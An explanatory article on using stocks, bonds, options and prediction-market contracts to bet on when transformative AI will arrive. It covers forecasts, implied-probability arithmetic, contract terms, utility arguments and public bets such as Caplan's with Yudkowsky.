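# Betting on AI timelines through public markets

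## What a bet on AI timelines needs from a market

Betting on AI timelines through public markets means buying or selling financial assets, such as shares, bonds and options, to profit from a belief about when transformative AI will arrive. Some forecasters expect it within a few years. If they are right and other investors don't yet agree, some assets are underpriced today and others overpriced, and anyone with a brokerage account can trade on the mispricing. Whether this works in practice depends on much more than the forecast.

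Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy or human prospects at least as much as the industrial revolution did, for example by automating most human work. A boom in software profits would not qualify. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy explained its use of the term in 2016, and in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, Muehlhauser reports that most people who encounter the definition picture something much too small. Muehlhauser charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history, and they changed far more after the industrial revolution than around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars.

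It is still unclear what counts as transformative AI. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) objects that it is unclear what a change comparable to the industrial revolution would consist of. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) instead sets the threshold at AI that replaces humans in at least half of economically useful work. The economists Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, mean AI with a large and lasting effect on living standards, chiefly through consumption or the risk of extinction. This definition is probably the most useful to an investor, since consumption and survival both affect what people will pay for an asset. But AI might not meet all these definitions in the same year.

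A timeline is a person's probability distribution over the dates when transformative AI might arrive. Forecasters usually quote only the median, the date by which they think arrival is as likely as not. The median isn't enough for betting, because two people who both name 2040 can assign very different probabilities to arrival by 2028.

### The spread of opinion in late 2026

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for its scenario *AI 2027*, has published some of the shortest AI timelines. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (November 2026) all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive during 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. By this they mean roughly the point at which a company would rather keep only its automated researchers than have the world's best human team working without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance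 that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. This second milestone is much closer to transformative AI than the first.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has a median estimate of 2040 for full automation. He discussed the question with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), an episode published on November 27. Their main disagreement was about a "software-only singularity", a feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI research so quickly that progress accelerates even with a fixed stock of computer chips. Erdil put the chance of this happening in the next three years at perhaps 10–20%, and Kokotajlo put it at more than 50%. Erdil still expects that by the end of 2027 AI will beat any video game on the Steam store and fold laundry through a robot at about human speed.

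Other informed people's forecasts fall in between or elsewhere on the curve. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030 (Patel 2026, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*). Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, sees a one-in-three chance, on the current trajectory, of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

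AI researchers give later dates in surveys. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites a large survey from 2023 with a median of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and of 2116 for the full automation of labour. Those answers are three years old, which is a long time in this field. The two questions are also similar, yet their medians are 69 years apart, which is a reason to be wary of treating a survey median as a settled belief. Differing definitions explain only part of the disagreement among experts. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often disagree widely.

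Timeline forecasts also change quickly. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in August, reported that their forecasts had hardly changed. Then the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4% even in their most aggressive model. An investor who built a position on the August forecast would have had to rethink it within a quarter.

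### The instruments

A share, or stock, is part ownership of a company. If a company with 1,000 shares pays out $5,000 in dividends, someone who owns one share gets $5. Shareholders gain from dividends and from a rising share price, as the investor guide *Stocks* explains, but if the company goes bankrupt, they are last to be paid, after its lenders.

Those lenders hold bonds. A bond is a loan that investors can trade, and its yield is the annual return it gives at its current price. A bond that pays $100 once, in ten years, yields 5% a year at a price of $61.39. If the price drops to $55.84, a new buyer gets the same $100 for less money and earns 6% a year, while the old holder has lost about 9%. Price and yield therefore always move in opposite directions. In Andrews and Farboodi's general formula, a bond that costs *V* today and pays one unit in *h* years has a yield of *V*^(−1/*h*) −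 1.

The real interest rate is the interest rate minus expected inflation. If a bond yields 5% and investors expect prices to rise by 3% a year, the real rate is about 2%. Some governments also sell bonds whose payments rise with inflation, so their yields give the real rate more or less directly.

An investor who expects a price to fall can take a short position. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) gives an example in its public bulletin *An Introduction to Short Sales*. The investor borrows a share, sells it for $60, buys it back later at $40, returns it to the lender and keeps the $20 difference, less costs. If the price rises to $80 instead, the investor loses $20. The potential loss is unlimited because the price has no upper limit. The investor also pays interest on the borrowed share and covers any dividend that falls due before returning it.

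The SEC's *An Introduction to Options* defines an option as the right to buy or sell an asset at a fixed price on or before a set date. A call option is the right to buy. Suppose a share trades at $100, and a $5 call option lets its owner buy the share for $120 at any time in the next year. If the share is at $150 when the year ends, the owner makes $30, or $25 after the cost of the option. If the share is at $119, the option expires worthless and the owner loses the $5.

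Leverage is the total value of a position, including any part bought with borrowed money, divided by the investor's own money in it. An investor with $10,000 of savings and a $10,000 loan can hold $20,000 of shares, a leverage of 2. If the shares fall 10%, the investor loses 20% of the savings. When a leveraged position falls far enough, the broker makes a margin call, a demand for more cash or collateral. The SEC warns that the broker may also sell the investor's shares without notice, and that investors can lose more than they put in.

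### Why being right is not enough

The usual objection to all such bets is the efficient-market hypothesis. *AGI and the EMH*, by tmychow, Halperin and Mazlish, states it loosely as the claim that a security's price already incorporates all public information about it, so that nobody should expect to make money systematically by trading. If public facts showed that a share was too cheap, investors would buy it until it no longer was. This does not make the price correct. tmychow and colleagues think that any given price is almost certainly wrong, but that nobody can tell in which direction.

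Share prices can reveal secret information. After the public announcement of the first hydrogen bomb tests in 1954, the economist Armen Alchian noticed that shares in lithium producers had risen by 461%, while shares in producers of other candidate metals had stayed flat. He correctly concluded that the bomb used lithium, which was secret. This example has limited relevance to AI timelines, because somebody already knew what was in the bomb and that knowledge could leak into trading, whereas nobody knows when transformative AI will arrive.

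The hypothesis matters to a bettor because even a correct forecast offers no expected profit if the price already reflects it. A ticket that pays $100 if transformative AI arrives before 2031, and nothing otherwise, might cost $50 (ignoring interest). Someone who puts the chance at 50% has no reason to buy it. If AI then arrives in 2030, a holder collects $100, but by that estimate the ticket was just as likely to expire worthless. Someone who puts the chance at 70% expects to gain $20 on each ticket bought, and someone who puts it at 20% expects to gain $30 on each ticket sold. All the expected profit comes from the difference between the bettor's probability and the one implied by the price.

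It is harder to infer a probability from the price of a real asset than from the price of this ticket. tmychow and colleagues mention a problem that the economist Eugene Fama described in 1970, which is that anyone who compares an actual price with the "right" one is also testing the model that produced the right one. An investor who concludes that bond yields are too low for a world about to be transformed is relying on a theory of what yields should be in such a world, and the theory, rather than the market, may be wrong.

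### Four requirements

A practical bet on timelines therefore has to meet four conditions.

1. The asset's value must depend on when transformative AI arrives. Something that would gain as much from arrival in 2045 as in 2028 is a bet on AI, not on a date. Shares are a muddier case than they look. A share price is what investors will pay now for a company's future payments, and Andrews and Farboodi point out that it can change because they expect different payments or because they value future money differently. tmychow and colleagues argue that even AI which turns out well could lower share prices, since it would raise the interest rates at which investors discount future profits.

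2. The price must reflect a different belief from the bettor's. This has to be checked asset by asset, since the people who trade government bonds and the people who trade chipmakers' shares need not agree about AI. tmychow and colleagues, writing just after the end of 2022, inferred from low long-term real interest rates that investors did not expect transformative AI for decades. Nothing obliges buyers of AI companies' shares to hold the same view.

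3. The investor must be able to hold the position until the price moves. Take the investor above, with $10,000 of savings and $10,000 of borrowed money in shares. If the shares fall by 45%, the position is worth $11,000, only $1,000 of it the investor's own, and a broker would very likely have sold by then. If the shares later triple from that low, an investor who put in the same savings and borrowed nothing has $16,500. The one who borrowed has at most about $1,000, despite having had the same opinion. Options fail in another way: a call that expires in December 2028 pays nothing for a rise in 2029.

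4. The winnings must still be useful. Andrews and Farboodi observe that a payment is worth nothing to investors if humanity is extinct when it falls due, and that it may also be worth nothing in an economy so abundant that everyone can already consume without limit. Speed matters as well. If a hostile AI took over and killed everyone overnight, prices would never have had a chance to correct. tmychow and colleagues reply that refusing to bet on these grounds takes two beliefs at once: that AI will go from harmless to overwhelming very suddenly, and that investors will fail to see it coming.

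That reply is weaker now than when they wrote it. Lifland and colleagues now think a superhuman AI researcher is likely in 2027, and they put the chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work by the end of that year at up to 65%. On their view, the whole process could take only a few months. An investor who shares that forecast has little time to be paid and spend the money.

The conditions also conflict with each other. An asset that pays out only once transformative AI exists depends directly on the arrival date, but it pays when money may matter least. The more usable profit comes earlier, when other investors begin to expect transformative AI and prices move. To earn that profit, a bettor also has to forecast when other investors will change their minds, which could be years before the technology arrives or only weeks.

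## Turning a date into a claim about prices

"Transformative AI will probably arrive by 2030" is a forecast about technology, and nobody can trade it in that form. To judge whether an asset is cheap given this forecast, an investor has to replace "probably" with a number, then estimate the asset's value both if transformative AI arrives by 2030 and if it doesn't.

### The implied probability

Suppose a share costs $100. It would be worth $400 with transformative AI by 2030 and $80 without it (these are invented figures, and they ignore interest). If *p* is the chance of arrival that makes $100 a fair price, then

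100 = 400*p* + 80(1 − *p*)

so *p* = 20/320, or 6.25%. For any asset with price *P*, value *G* if AI arrives and value *B* if it doesn't, the implied probability is (*P* − *B*)/(*G* − *B*).

An investor who puts the chance at 40% values the share at 0.4 × $400 + 0.6 × $80 = $208. That is more than twice the price, so the share looks like a bargain.

Suppose instead that the share would be worth only $150 if AI arrives. The implied probability rises to 20/70, or about 29%, and the same investor's valuation drops to $108. Nearly all the expected profit is gone, although the investor's view of the date hasn't changed. If AI's arrival would make the share worth less than $130, an investor who gives it a 40% chance should expect to lose money. Two people who agree on the chance of AI by 2030 can therefore take opposite sides of the trade if they disagree about what the share would then be worth.

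A $100 investment in a broad share fund may grow to something closer to $150 than $400. On Metaculus, a website where volunteers post forecasts without staking money, the median forecast for average world economic growth five years after artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI as capable as a person) is 7.4% a year. Five years of growth at that rate would make the economy 43% larger, and a fund that kept pace would turn $100 into $143. Only 35 people contributed to that forecast. Shares could also grow faster than the economy if profits took a larger part of output, or if investors expected the growth to continue. Still, a short timeline alone doesn't justify assuming a fourfold gain.

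The formula also assumes a dollar is equally useful whether or not AI arrives, which is doubtful if AI makes everyone rich or kills them.

### Four scenarios

The $400 stands for everything that could follow arrival, and some of those outcomes would be terrible for shareholders.

In the most favourable scenario, the economy grows fast and shareholders in general benefit. Eden and Mowshowitz mostly had this kind of scenario in mind when they discussed how to invest for AGI with the trader Noah Kreutter in November 2023. Eden, a biotech investor, thought an ordinary index fund might capture much of the value. Such a fund automatically holds more of the companies that do well, and a listed company may buy a successful private one. Shares in companies that missed the growth could still fall a long way.

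A few private owners might instead take most of the gains. Eden pointed out that the public couldn't buy shares in OpenAI or Anthropic at the time of the discussion. An index fund could do badly if the winners were private and took customers from listed companies.

In a catastrophe, it makes no difference what anyone owned. For milder disasters, Eden suggested putting a few percent of a portfolio into things like stored food and hidden gold coins, but another participant in the discussion doubted that buried gold would matter much if AI went badly.

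Finally, a government might slow AI down or take it over. On Metaculus, 97 forecasters put the chance that a government project will develop the first AGI at 11%. A slowdown and a takeover would affect prices very differently, so they have separate rows in the table below. Cells not marked "conjecture" follow the views in the 2023 discussion, which were also educated guesses.

| Scenario | Shares | Long-term bonds | Land and property | Cash |
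|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast growth, gains spread across shareholders | A broad index rises strongly; companies that AI displaces fall | Fall, because interest rates rise | Cheap property rises; cities that depend on office work do worse | Earns rising interest |
| Fast growth, gains go to a few private owners | Conjecture: many listed companies fall as private rivals take their customers | Fall, because interest rates still rise | Conjecture: rises if the new rich compete for it | Earns rising interest |
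| Catastrophe | Worthless if nobody survives | Worthless | Worthless | Worthless |
| Government slowdown | Conjecture: AI companies fall; others change little | Conjecture: hold their value or gain, because investors expect less growth | Conjecture: changes little | Conjecture: changes little |
| Government takeover | Conjecture: depends on what the state pays the old owners | Conjecture: fall if the state borrows heavily | Conjecture: keeps its value unless the state taxes or seizes it | Conjecture: loses value if inflation is high |

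Taxes could change every row in which people survive. One participant in the discussion expected that wider inequality and costlier government borrowing might lead to very large tax increases, possibly including a tax on wealth or unrealized investment gains.

The earlier calculation can be extended to include these scenarios. The investor who sees a 40% chance of AI arriving by 2030 might divide it equally between spread-out growth, private capture, catastrophe and a government takeover, at 10% each. If the share is worth $400, $60, $0 and $80 in those scenarios, and $80 if AI doesn't arrive by 2030, the investor's valuation is 40 + 6 + 0 + 8 + 48 = $102. This investor has almost no expected profit, despite thinking arrival is more than six times as likely as the price implied in the earlier calculation.

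A slowdown belongs in the remaining 60%, because it would keep AI from arriving by 2030. It would probably also make the share worth less than $80. If the average value without AI is $75, the share's expected value is $99, and this investor has no reason to buy.

### Earnings and repricing

An investor who is right about AI timelines can make money from a company's shares in two ways. The company may earn large profits once transformative AI exists, or other investors may come to expect those profits and bid up the share price beforehand.

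An investor who waits for the earnings doesn't need anyone else to be persuaded early, but the wait may be longer than the timeline suggests. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when AI can do the work, when businesses deploy it, and when society is transformed. Profits depend mostly on deployment, so someone whose 2030 forecast is about what AI can do in a laboratory should expect the earnings some time later, and must be able to hold the share until then.

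An investor can profit before any transformative AI exists if other investors raise the probability they assign to it. In the $400 example, each percentage point they add to the implied probability adds $3.20 to the share price. If they move from 6.25% to 20%, the price rises to $144, and the investor can sell at a 44% profit.

Other investors' estimates could also move the other way. Suppose AI will arrive in 2029, but a few disappointing models in 2027 lead other investors to cut their estimate to 3%. The share drops to $89.60, and anyone who has to sell then loses about 10% despite a correct forecast. Each year without transformative AI also leaves less time before 2030, so the price tends to drift towards $80 unless investors become more optimistic about AI.

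Suppose an investor plans to sell at the end of 2027 and thinks it equally likely that others will have moved by then to 20%, for a price of $144, or to 3%, for a price of $89.60. The expected sale price is the average of the two, $116.80. The investor's own estimate of 40% doesn't enter the calculation. It may be a reason to think that others will eventually agree, but the profit depends on what they believe on the day of the sale.

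Changes in opinion about AI dates are hard to predict. In February 2025 the median answer to Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) was April 2030. It was April 2033 in a copy of the page that Longterm Wiki stored in February 2026, and by the middle of 2026 it had moved back to November 2030. Anyone who bet in early 2025 that the crowd would soon move to earlier dates would have been wrong for a year. The trend is much clearer over a longer period. Sarma and colleagues report that Metaculus forecasts of this kind went from about 50 years away to about five. These forecasters don't set share prices, but there is no obvious reason why investors' opinions should move more smoothly.

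The forum post *Quick thoughts on investing for transformative AI (TAI)* considers an investor who wants to spend the profits on making AI safe. For the bet to work, the market has to start pricing AI correctly after the investor buys, and long enough before transformative AI arrives for the money to be spent usefully. The post gives a rough guess of 25% that investing for transformative AI works out, though its author admits to not having thought seriously about the number. It also warns that unusually high returns across the whole market probably won't appear until transformative AI is close, even if progress is gradual. If so, anyone who holds a broad index would have little time to spend the profits.

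### Contracts that pay on an AI milestone

Prediction markets sell real versions of the $100 ticket described earlier. A typical contract pays $1 if an event happens by a given date, so a price of 64 cents implies a probability of about 64%. The buyer doesn't have to guess what a company would be worth after the event.

The Information reported in late 2025 that prices on Kalshi and Polymarket, the two biggest such markets, implied an 11–15% chance of OpenAI announcing AGI during the following year. The crypto wallet Solflare carries copies of Kalshi's contracts. Its page *When will any company achieve AGI?* listed prices in June 2026 for an announcement by any company, and *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* listed prices in April 2026 for OpenAI alone. The table compares these prices with the unpaid forecasts on Metaculus.

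| Question | What has to happen | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Kalshi, any company (June 2026) | A company explicitly announces that it has achieved AGI | 64% before 2029, 71% before 2030, 73% before 2031 |
| Kalshi, OpenAI (April 2026) | OpenAI announces that it has attained AGI | 15% before 2027, 26% before 2028, 44% before 2030 |
| Metaculus, general AI (mid-2026) | One system passes a set of capability tests | 25% by March 2028, 50% by November 2030, 75% by October 2036 |

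Payouts on the Kalshi contracts depend on a company's choice of words. In the any-company contract, "AGI-like" and "near-AGI" don't count, but a plain statement that the company has achieved AGI does, and the rules don't require any test of the system. The company doesn't have to be a leading lab. A private firm qualifies if its identity is verifiable and at least two of the listed news organisations have covered its finances or profile. A start-up could therefore trigger the payout with a press release, and buyers could get nothing if a lab built a transformative system but avoided the term.

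The Metaculus question is about what an AI system can do. *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on the play-money site Manifold, quotes one of the tests, which requires the system to reliably pass a two-hour conversation, with images and audio as well as text, in which judges ask difficult questions to try to tell it from a human. The Metaculus figures imply that the chance of such a system before 2029 is somewhere between 25% and 50%, well below Kalshi's 64% for an announcement. The two sites have different forecasters, which could explain some of the gap, but the most natural explanation is that AGI is easier to announce than to build. Kalshi's 64% therefore doesn't mean that traders expect transformative AI by 2029.

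Other contracts also have terms that don't match the belief a trader may want to bet on. Kalshi's contract on a mathematics milestone pays only if an AI wins one of two named competition prizes, so an AI that proved famous theorems without winning either would not count. Kalshi's contract on AI pauses is too broad. It pays if xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepMind pauses work on any model, or any other AI research, for safety reasons. A brief halt to one small project might qualify, so the contract is a poor way to bet on a serious government slowdown.

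Announcement contracts also favour people who know a company's plans. Kalshi bars anyone with material non-public information from trading the any-company contract, but The Information reported that companies were rushing to stop employees from betting on confidential information. An outsider with an excellent technical forecast might be trading against someone who has seen the draft press release.

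Long-dated contracts also tie up money. *Long-Run Prediction Markets Just Got More Accurate*, a blog post about Kalshi's decision to pay interest, points out that traders can only win what other traders lose, minus fees, while a random selection of shares earns about 7% a year on average. Someone who bought the "before 2029" contract at 64 cents in June 2026 and thought the true chance was 75% would expect to gain 11 cents, or about 6.5% a year if they held the contract until the end of 2028. An 11-point disagreement with the market therefore gives roughly the same expected return as ordinary shares.

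Interest on open positions improves the return from holding a long-dated contract. As of December 2026 Kalshi pays 3.5% a year on cash and open positions to eligible US users with an average balance of at least $250, though it can change the rate at any time. Polymarket pays 4%, but in March 2026 its list of eligible contracts covered only elections, political leaders and a Ukraine ceasefire. Interest should also make prices more accurate. If an event is nearly impossible but its contract trades at 5 cents, a sceptic can pay 95 cents for the opposite side and collect $1 in four years. That is a return of only 1.3% a year, and without interest few people would bother, so the price could stay too high indefinitely.

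A trader can combine two expiry dates to bet on a single year. At the June prices, "yes" on an announcement before 2031 cost 73 cents and "no" on one before 2030 cost about 29 cents. The pair cost about $1.02 and pays $2 if the first announcement comes during 2030 and $1 otherwise. Since the trader gets $1 back either way, the bet in effect costs about 2 cents for a chance at another dollar, which looks very cheap.

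But traders can't always buy or sell at the listed price. In November 2026, Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* offered "yes" on the most popular range at 68.3 cents and "no" at 37.3 cents, so buying both cost 105.6 cents for a certain payout of $1. A gap that large on either half of the 2030 trade would wipe out its apparent discount. The whole question had attracted only about $319,000 of trading, although The Information reported that bets on the release of one OpenAI model had reached nearly $10 million.

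The exchange may also restrict large positions. Kalshi's terms for the pause contract set a "position accountability level" of $25,000 per member for each version of the contract. A trader can exceed this level, but the exchange can then ask the trader to explain the position and order them to stop adding to it. A 2024 Kalshi filing with the US derivatives regulator allows a multiple of the usual level for market makers, the firms that continuously offer to buy and sell. If the same level applied to the AGI contracts, an ordinary member who spent $25,000 at 64 cents would collect about $39,000 after a qualifying announcement, a profit of about $14,000.

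## Whether the winnings would be worth having

Some people argue that nobody with short timelines should bet on them, because transformative AI could leave the winner dead or too rich to care about the winnings. On this view, people who expect transformative AI soon would do better to spend their money now than to tie it up in a bet until it is no use to them.

A bettor can't escape this problem by selling early if other traders foresee it too. Suppose an asset pays $100 on the day after transformative AI arrives, and everyone knows money will be worthless by then. Nobody will buy the asset on the last day, so nobody will buy it the day before either, because they couldn't resell it. The same reasoning applies to every earlier day, so the asset is worth nothing now, even if everyone is certain that AI is close.

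The argument against betting only works if money is sure to become worthless. Say an asset pays $100 if AI arrives, and investors see a 20% chance that the $100 will still buy what it buys today and an 80% chance that it will buy nothing. The asset is worth about $6 while they put the chance of AI at 30%, and about $20 once they are certain AI is coming. Someone who buys at $6 can sell at a profit when other investors become more confident that AI is coming.

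Spending the money also helps less than it seems to. Economists often treat the utility of money as logarithmic, which means an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who is twice as rich. Suppose a person has $3 million of savings and future earnings to spend over 50 years, or $60,000 a year, and learns that there is a 50% chance everyone will die in five years. Ignoring interest, the best plan is to spend about $109,000 a year for five years, then about $54,500 a year if they survive. This is only as good as spending 3% more in every year of life under the old plan. Interest on borrowed money could easily cancel the gain.

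### One bet in five futures

The same measure of utility can be applied to a bet. Suppose an investor has $1 million, counting future wages, and bets $10,000 at odds of 3 to 1 that transformative AI will arrive by 2030. The odds imply a 25% chance, and the investor believes it is 40%. In plain dollars the expected profit is 0.4 × $30,000 − 0.6 × $10,000 = $6,000. If *w* is the investor's other wealth after AI arrives, the expected change in utility is

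0.4 ln(1 + 30,000/*w*) + 0.6 ln(1 − 10,000/1,000,000)

Multiplying by 1,000,000 converts the result into today's dollars. Each row of the table assumes that AI's arrival would have only the outcome shown.

| Outcome if AI arrives | Investor's other wealth | Value of the bet |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual change, with wealth about the same | $1 million | +$5,800 |
| Fast growth that makes the investor ten times richer | $10 million | −$4,800 |
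| The investor's wages vanish | $500,000 | +$17,300 |
| Nobody survives | None | −$6,000 |
| Wealth stays the same, but a tax takes half the profit | $1 million | About zero |

The advice to spend instead is right if everyone ends up rich or dead, but wrong if the transition is gradual or the investor loses their wages. If the investor divides the 40% equally among the last four rows, the bet is worth about $1,600. Roughly three quarters of the benefit from winning comes from the 10% chance that AI arrives and the investor's wages vanish.

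### Insurance and survival

Someone who expects AI to take away their wages may want this bet even if they think AI is no more likely than the odds imply. In the third row, the odds imply a 25% chance of AI, but the bet is worth taking for such a person if they put the chance at more than about 15%. Homeowners buy fire insurance for the same reason, even though they expect to pay more in premiums than they get back. An investor who expects AI to make them ten times richer would need to put the chance at more than 77%.

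*The Main Way To Save Your Children From AI*, a post on the personal-finance blog Financial Samurai, describes a father who wants to have $250,000 of AI investments in 15 years in case his son can't find a good career. At a return of 2% a year, he would need to invest about $186,000 today. But if private companies take most of the gains from AI, his listed shares might fall just as his son's job prospects disappear.

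People who expect fast AI to kill everyone have a reason to bet on slow AI, since they can use the winnings only if they survive. A commenter on *Quick thoughts on investing for transformative AI (TAI)* suggests that they invest as if a recession or something else will burst the AI bubble and delay the technology. A contract that pays if governments halt AI development has the same appeal, but it is less useful to someone who wants to spend the winnings on safety, since the halt may already have removed much of the danger.

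### Taxes, seizures and public payments

Governments could reduce the value of the winnings by taxing or seizing some of them, or by making everyone richer, so that the winnings matter less. In the example, a public payment that doubled the investor's wealth would cancel the benefit of the bet as completely as the 50% tax. Both policies are most likely in futures where AI has made a few shareholders extremely rich and put many other people out of work, which is also when a bet on AI shares pays the most.

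AI companies have started to give some of their wealth away. Rao reported in October that Anthropic had pledged at least 5% of its shares to a public-benefit fund and was preparing its initial public offering (IPO, its first sale of shares to the public) while public reactions to AI grew more negative (*Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund*, 2026). At the $1.5 trillion valuation in AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026), 5% of the company is worth $75 billion. Its seven co-founders have also promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the IPO price.

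An outside shareholder loses little from these gifts, but governments may well ask for more than 5%. They do have a reason to limit what they take, because a government that wants investors to pay for more chips and power stations has to convince them that they will keep a good part of the returns.

### Tyler Cowen's challenge

The economist Tyler Cowen thinks people who fear an AI catastrophe should bet on falling share prices. In Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026), he suggests that they leave most of their money invested as usual and spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on put options. A put is the right to sell an asset at a set price, so its value rises when the asset's price falls. Cowen has in mind puts that pay only after a very large fall. If a share fund trades at $100, for example, the right to sell it at $70 during the next year might cost $1. If the fund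 then drops to $40, that right is worth $30.

Cowen expects most AI catastrophes to include frightening events well before everyone dies, which would give people who own puts time to cash them in. Owning AI shares doesn't answer the challenge, because shares earn a normal return even if their owner is wrong about AI. Cowen suspects that people who won't buy puts don't really believe AI will turn out that badly.

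The science writer Tom Chivers, whom Cowen quotes, replies that AI will most likely make the economy boom, which would make shorting shares a terrible idea, and that it might kill everyone, which would make shorting pointless. Similarly, the journalist Matthew Yglesias says in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I* (2026) that the investment advice he has heard from people worried about AI safety was mostly optimistic, including "buy Nvidia", which paid off well. These people expect AI to become extremely powerful, and that matters more for share prices than whether the chance of extinction is 5% or 85%. The view most opposed to theirs is that AI is a bubble.

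In November 2024 the blog Model Thinking tried to settle the question with a formal model, and *Do negative potential effects of AI imply shorting the market?* (2025) reprints much of it. The model's investor chooses how much to spend and how to divide the rest between a safe bond, an AI share and another share. A higher chance of doom makes the investor spend more but doesn't change the mix of assets, because death would make every asset equally useless. But the model assumes that average returns and risks stay the same over time, which rules out the crash that Cowen expects before the catastrophe.

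The dispute is therefore mostly about whether there would be any warning before a catastrophe. Cowen's follow-up post on Marginal Revolution, *Adding to the barrel of finance fallacies* (2026), answers people who think AI would take control before anyone became worried. Cowen finds it odd that these people, who are already worried, assume mounting incidents will persuade nobody else. Rohit Krishnan, of the blog Strange Loop Canon, partly agrees, and asks why anyone who doesn't expect a nearly instant catastrophe wouldn't keep buying long-dated puts. But Krishnan warns that many bets on a crash can wipe out an investor before the market falls, and concludes that someone who expects no warning at all has nothing to bet on.

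In late February 2026, Citrini Research published a thought experiment in which AI pushes unemployment above 10% by 2028 and sets off a financial crisis. The Irish Times' *Wall Street's latest AI jitters reveal a nervous market* (2026) describes how the post briefly shook Wall Street and hurt software shares. Cowen dismissed the post's economics, but the episode supports his claim that markets can react long before a catastrophe. It also shows that the chance to sell may be short. A warning helps the owner of a put only if share prices fall a long way. If people slowly lost control of AI while the companies that sold it made record profits, the puts might never pay.

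Whether the puts are worth buying also depends on how likely a catastrophe is. Suppose someone sees a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe over ten years and thinks half of such catastrophes would begin with a crash that makes the $1 put worth $30. That adds about 0.5 percentage points to the annual chance of a crash, and 15 cents to the value of the put. The other 85 cents of value would have to come from ordinary crashes, and sellers of this kind of protection usually charge more than they expect to pay out. A 50% chance of catastrophe would add 75 cents instead of 15. Cowen's advice makes much more sense for someone who is nearly certain of disaster, and expects to see it coming, than for someone who is moderately worried.

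### Paying the pessimist first

The economist Bryan Caplan found a way to bet on the end of the world that pays the pessimist while money is still useful. In January 2017 he paid $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who expects AI to destroy humanity (Caplan 2017). Yudkowsky will owe $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control hasn't ended the world before January 1, 2030.

*My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* sets out the terms of Caplan's bet. Caplan wins if the world hasn't ended, meaning that biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface. In theory, he also wins if someone deliberately uses an AI under their control to end the world. If either man dies of other causes, the bet passes to his heirs. Caplan sees it mainly as a bet that real interest rates will stay below 5.5% a year, because at that rate $100 would double by 2030 anyway.

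Caplan (2026), in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, announced a similar bet with Greg Colbourn, who received $250 and will owe $500, adjusted for inflation, on the same date. Since less than four years remained, Colbourn is in effect borrowing at a real interest rate of about 19% a year or more. Anyone who can borrow at a lower rate should prefer an ordinary loan, which also wouldn't have to be repaid if the world ended. *AGI and the EMH*, by Chow (who posts as tmychow), Halperin and Mazlish, likewise suggests that people who think markets are wrong about AI can borrow cheaply now. One advantage of a public bet over a loan is that it shows other people how seriously the pessimist takes the danger.

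Caplan says he has never met an "AI doomer" who claimed to be borrowing heavily to enjoy the last few years, and thinks they obviously would if they took their own view seriously. The lack of such borrowing is weak evidence of insincerity, because even with a 50% chance of death within five years, the spending spree in the earlier example was worth no more than a 3% rise in yearly spending, before counting interest on the debt.

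An exchange would struggle to offer Caplan's bet. On a prediction market, both sides pay before the event, so the exchange already holds the winner's money. In Caplan's bet, the pessimist has to receive cash now and pay years later, so somebody has to trust them. Caplan could make the bet because he was willing to trust Yudkowsky to pay. If an exchange instead demanded the $200 in advance as security, a pessimist who received $100 would have $100 less to spend until 2030 than if they hadn't bet.

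Other bets between individuals pay the optimist about AI progress only after the economy has changed. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) records one from August 2026, in which the philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. MacAskill's side wins if US economic output per person, after inflation, grows by at least 15% in a single year by the end of 2033. At these odds, his side breaks even if the chance of winning is 20%. But if the boom also doubled the winners' other wealth, each dollar would be worth half as much to them under logarithmic utility, and the bet would be worthwhile only if they put the chance above about 33%.

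### Mission hedging

Some people want money to donate. If fast progress makes AI more dangerous, a donation to safety research may do the most good when progress is fast. A donor can prepare for this by holding assets that gain value when AI progress speeds up, a strategy called mission hedging.

Suppose fast and slow AI progress are equally likely, and a donor's dollar does one unit of good if progress is slow and three if it is fast. A broad share fund will be worth $110 either way, while a fund of AI shares will be worth $150 if progress is fast and $70 if it is slow. Both are worth $110 on average. The broad fund does 0.5 × 330 + 0.5 × 110 = 220 units of good on average, and the AI fund does 0.5 × 450 + 0.5 × 70 = 260. By choosing the AI fund, the donor can expect to do about 18% more good with the same expected return.

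Michael Dickens doubts that real AI shares follow AI progress closely enough. Dickens's *Philanthropists Probably Shouldn’t Mission-Hedge AI Progress* uses data up to 2022 to compare several share indexes with measures of progress. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two always moved together, and 0 that they were unrelated. Semiconductor shares had a correlation of only 0.17 with AI test scores, barely higher than the 0.15 for the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. Dickens guessed that even a carefully designed hedge would probably not get above 0.5.

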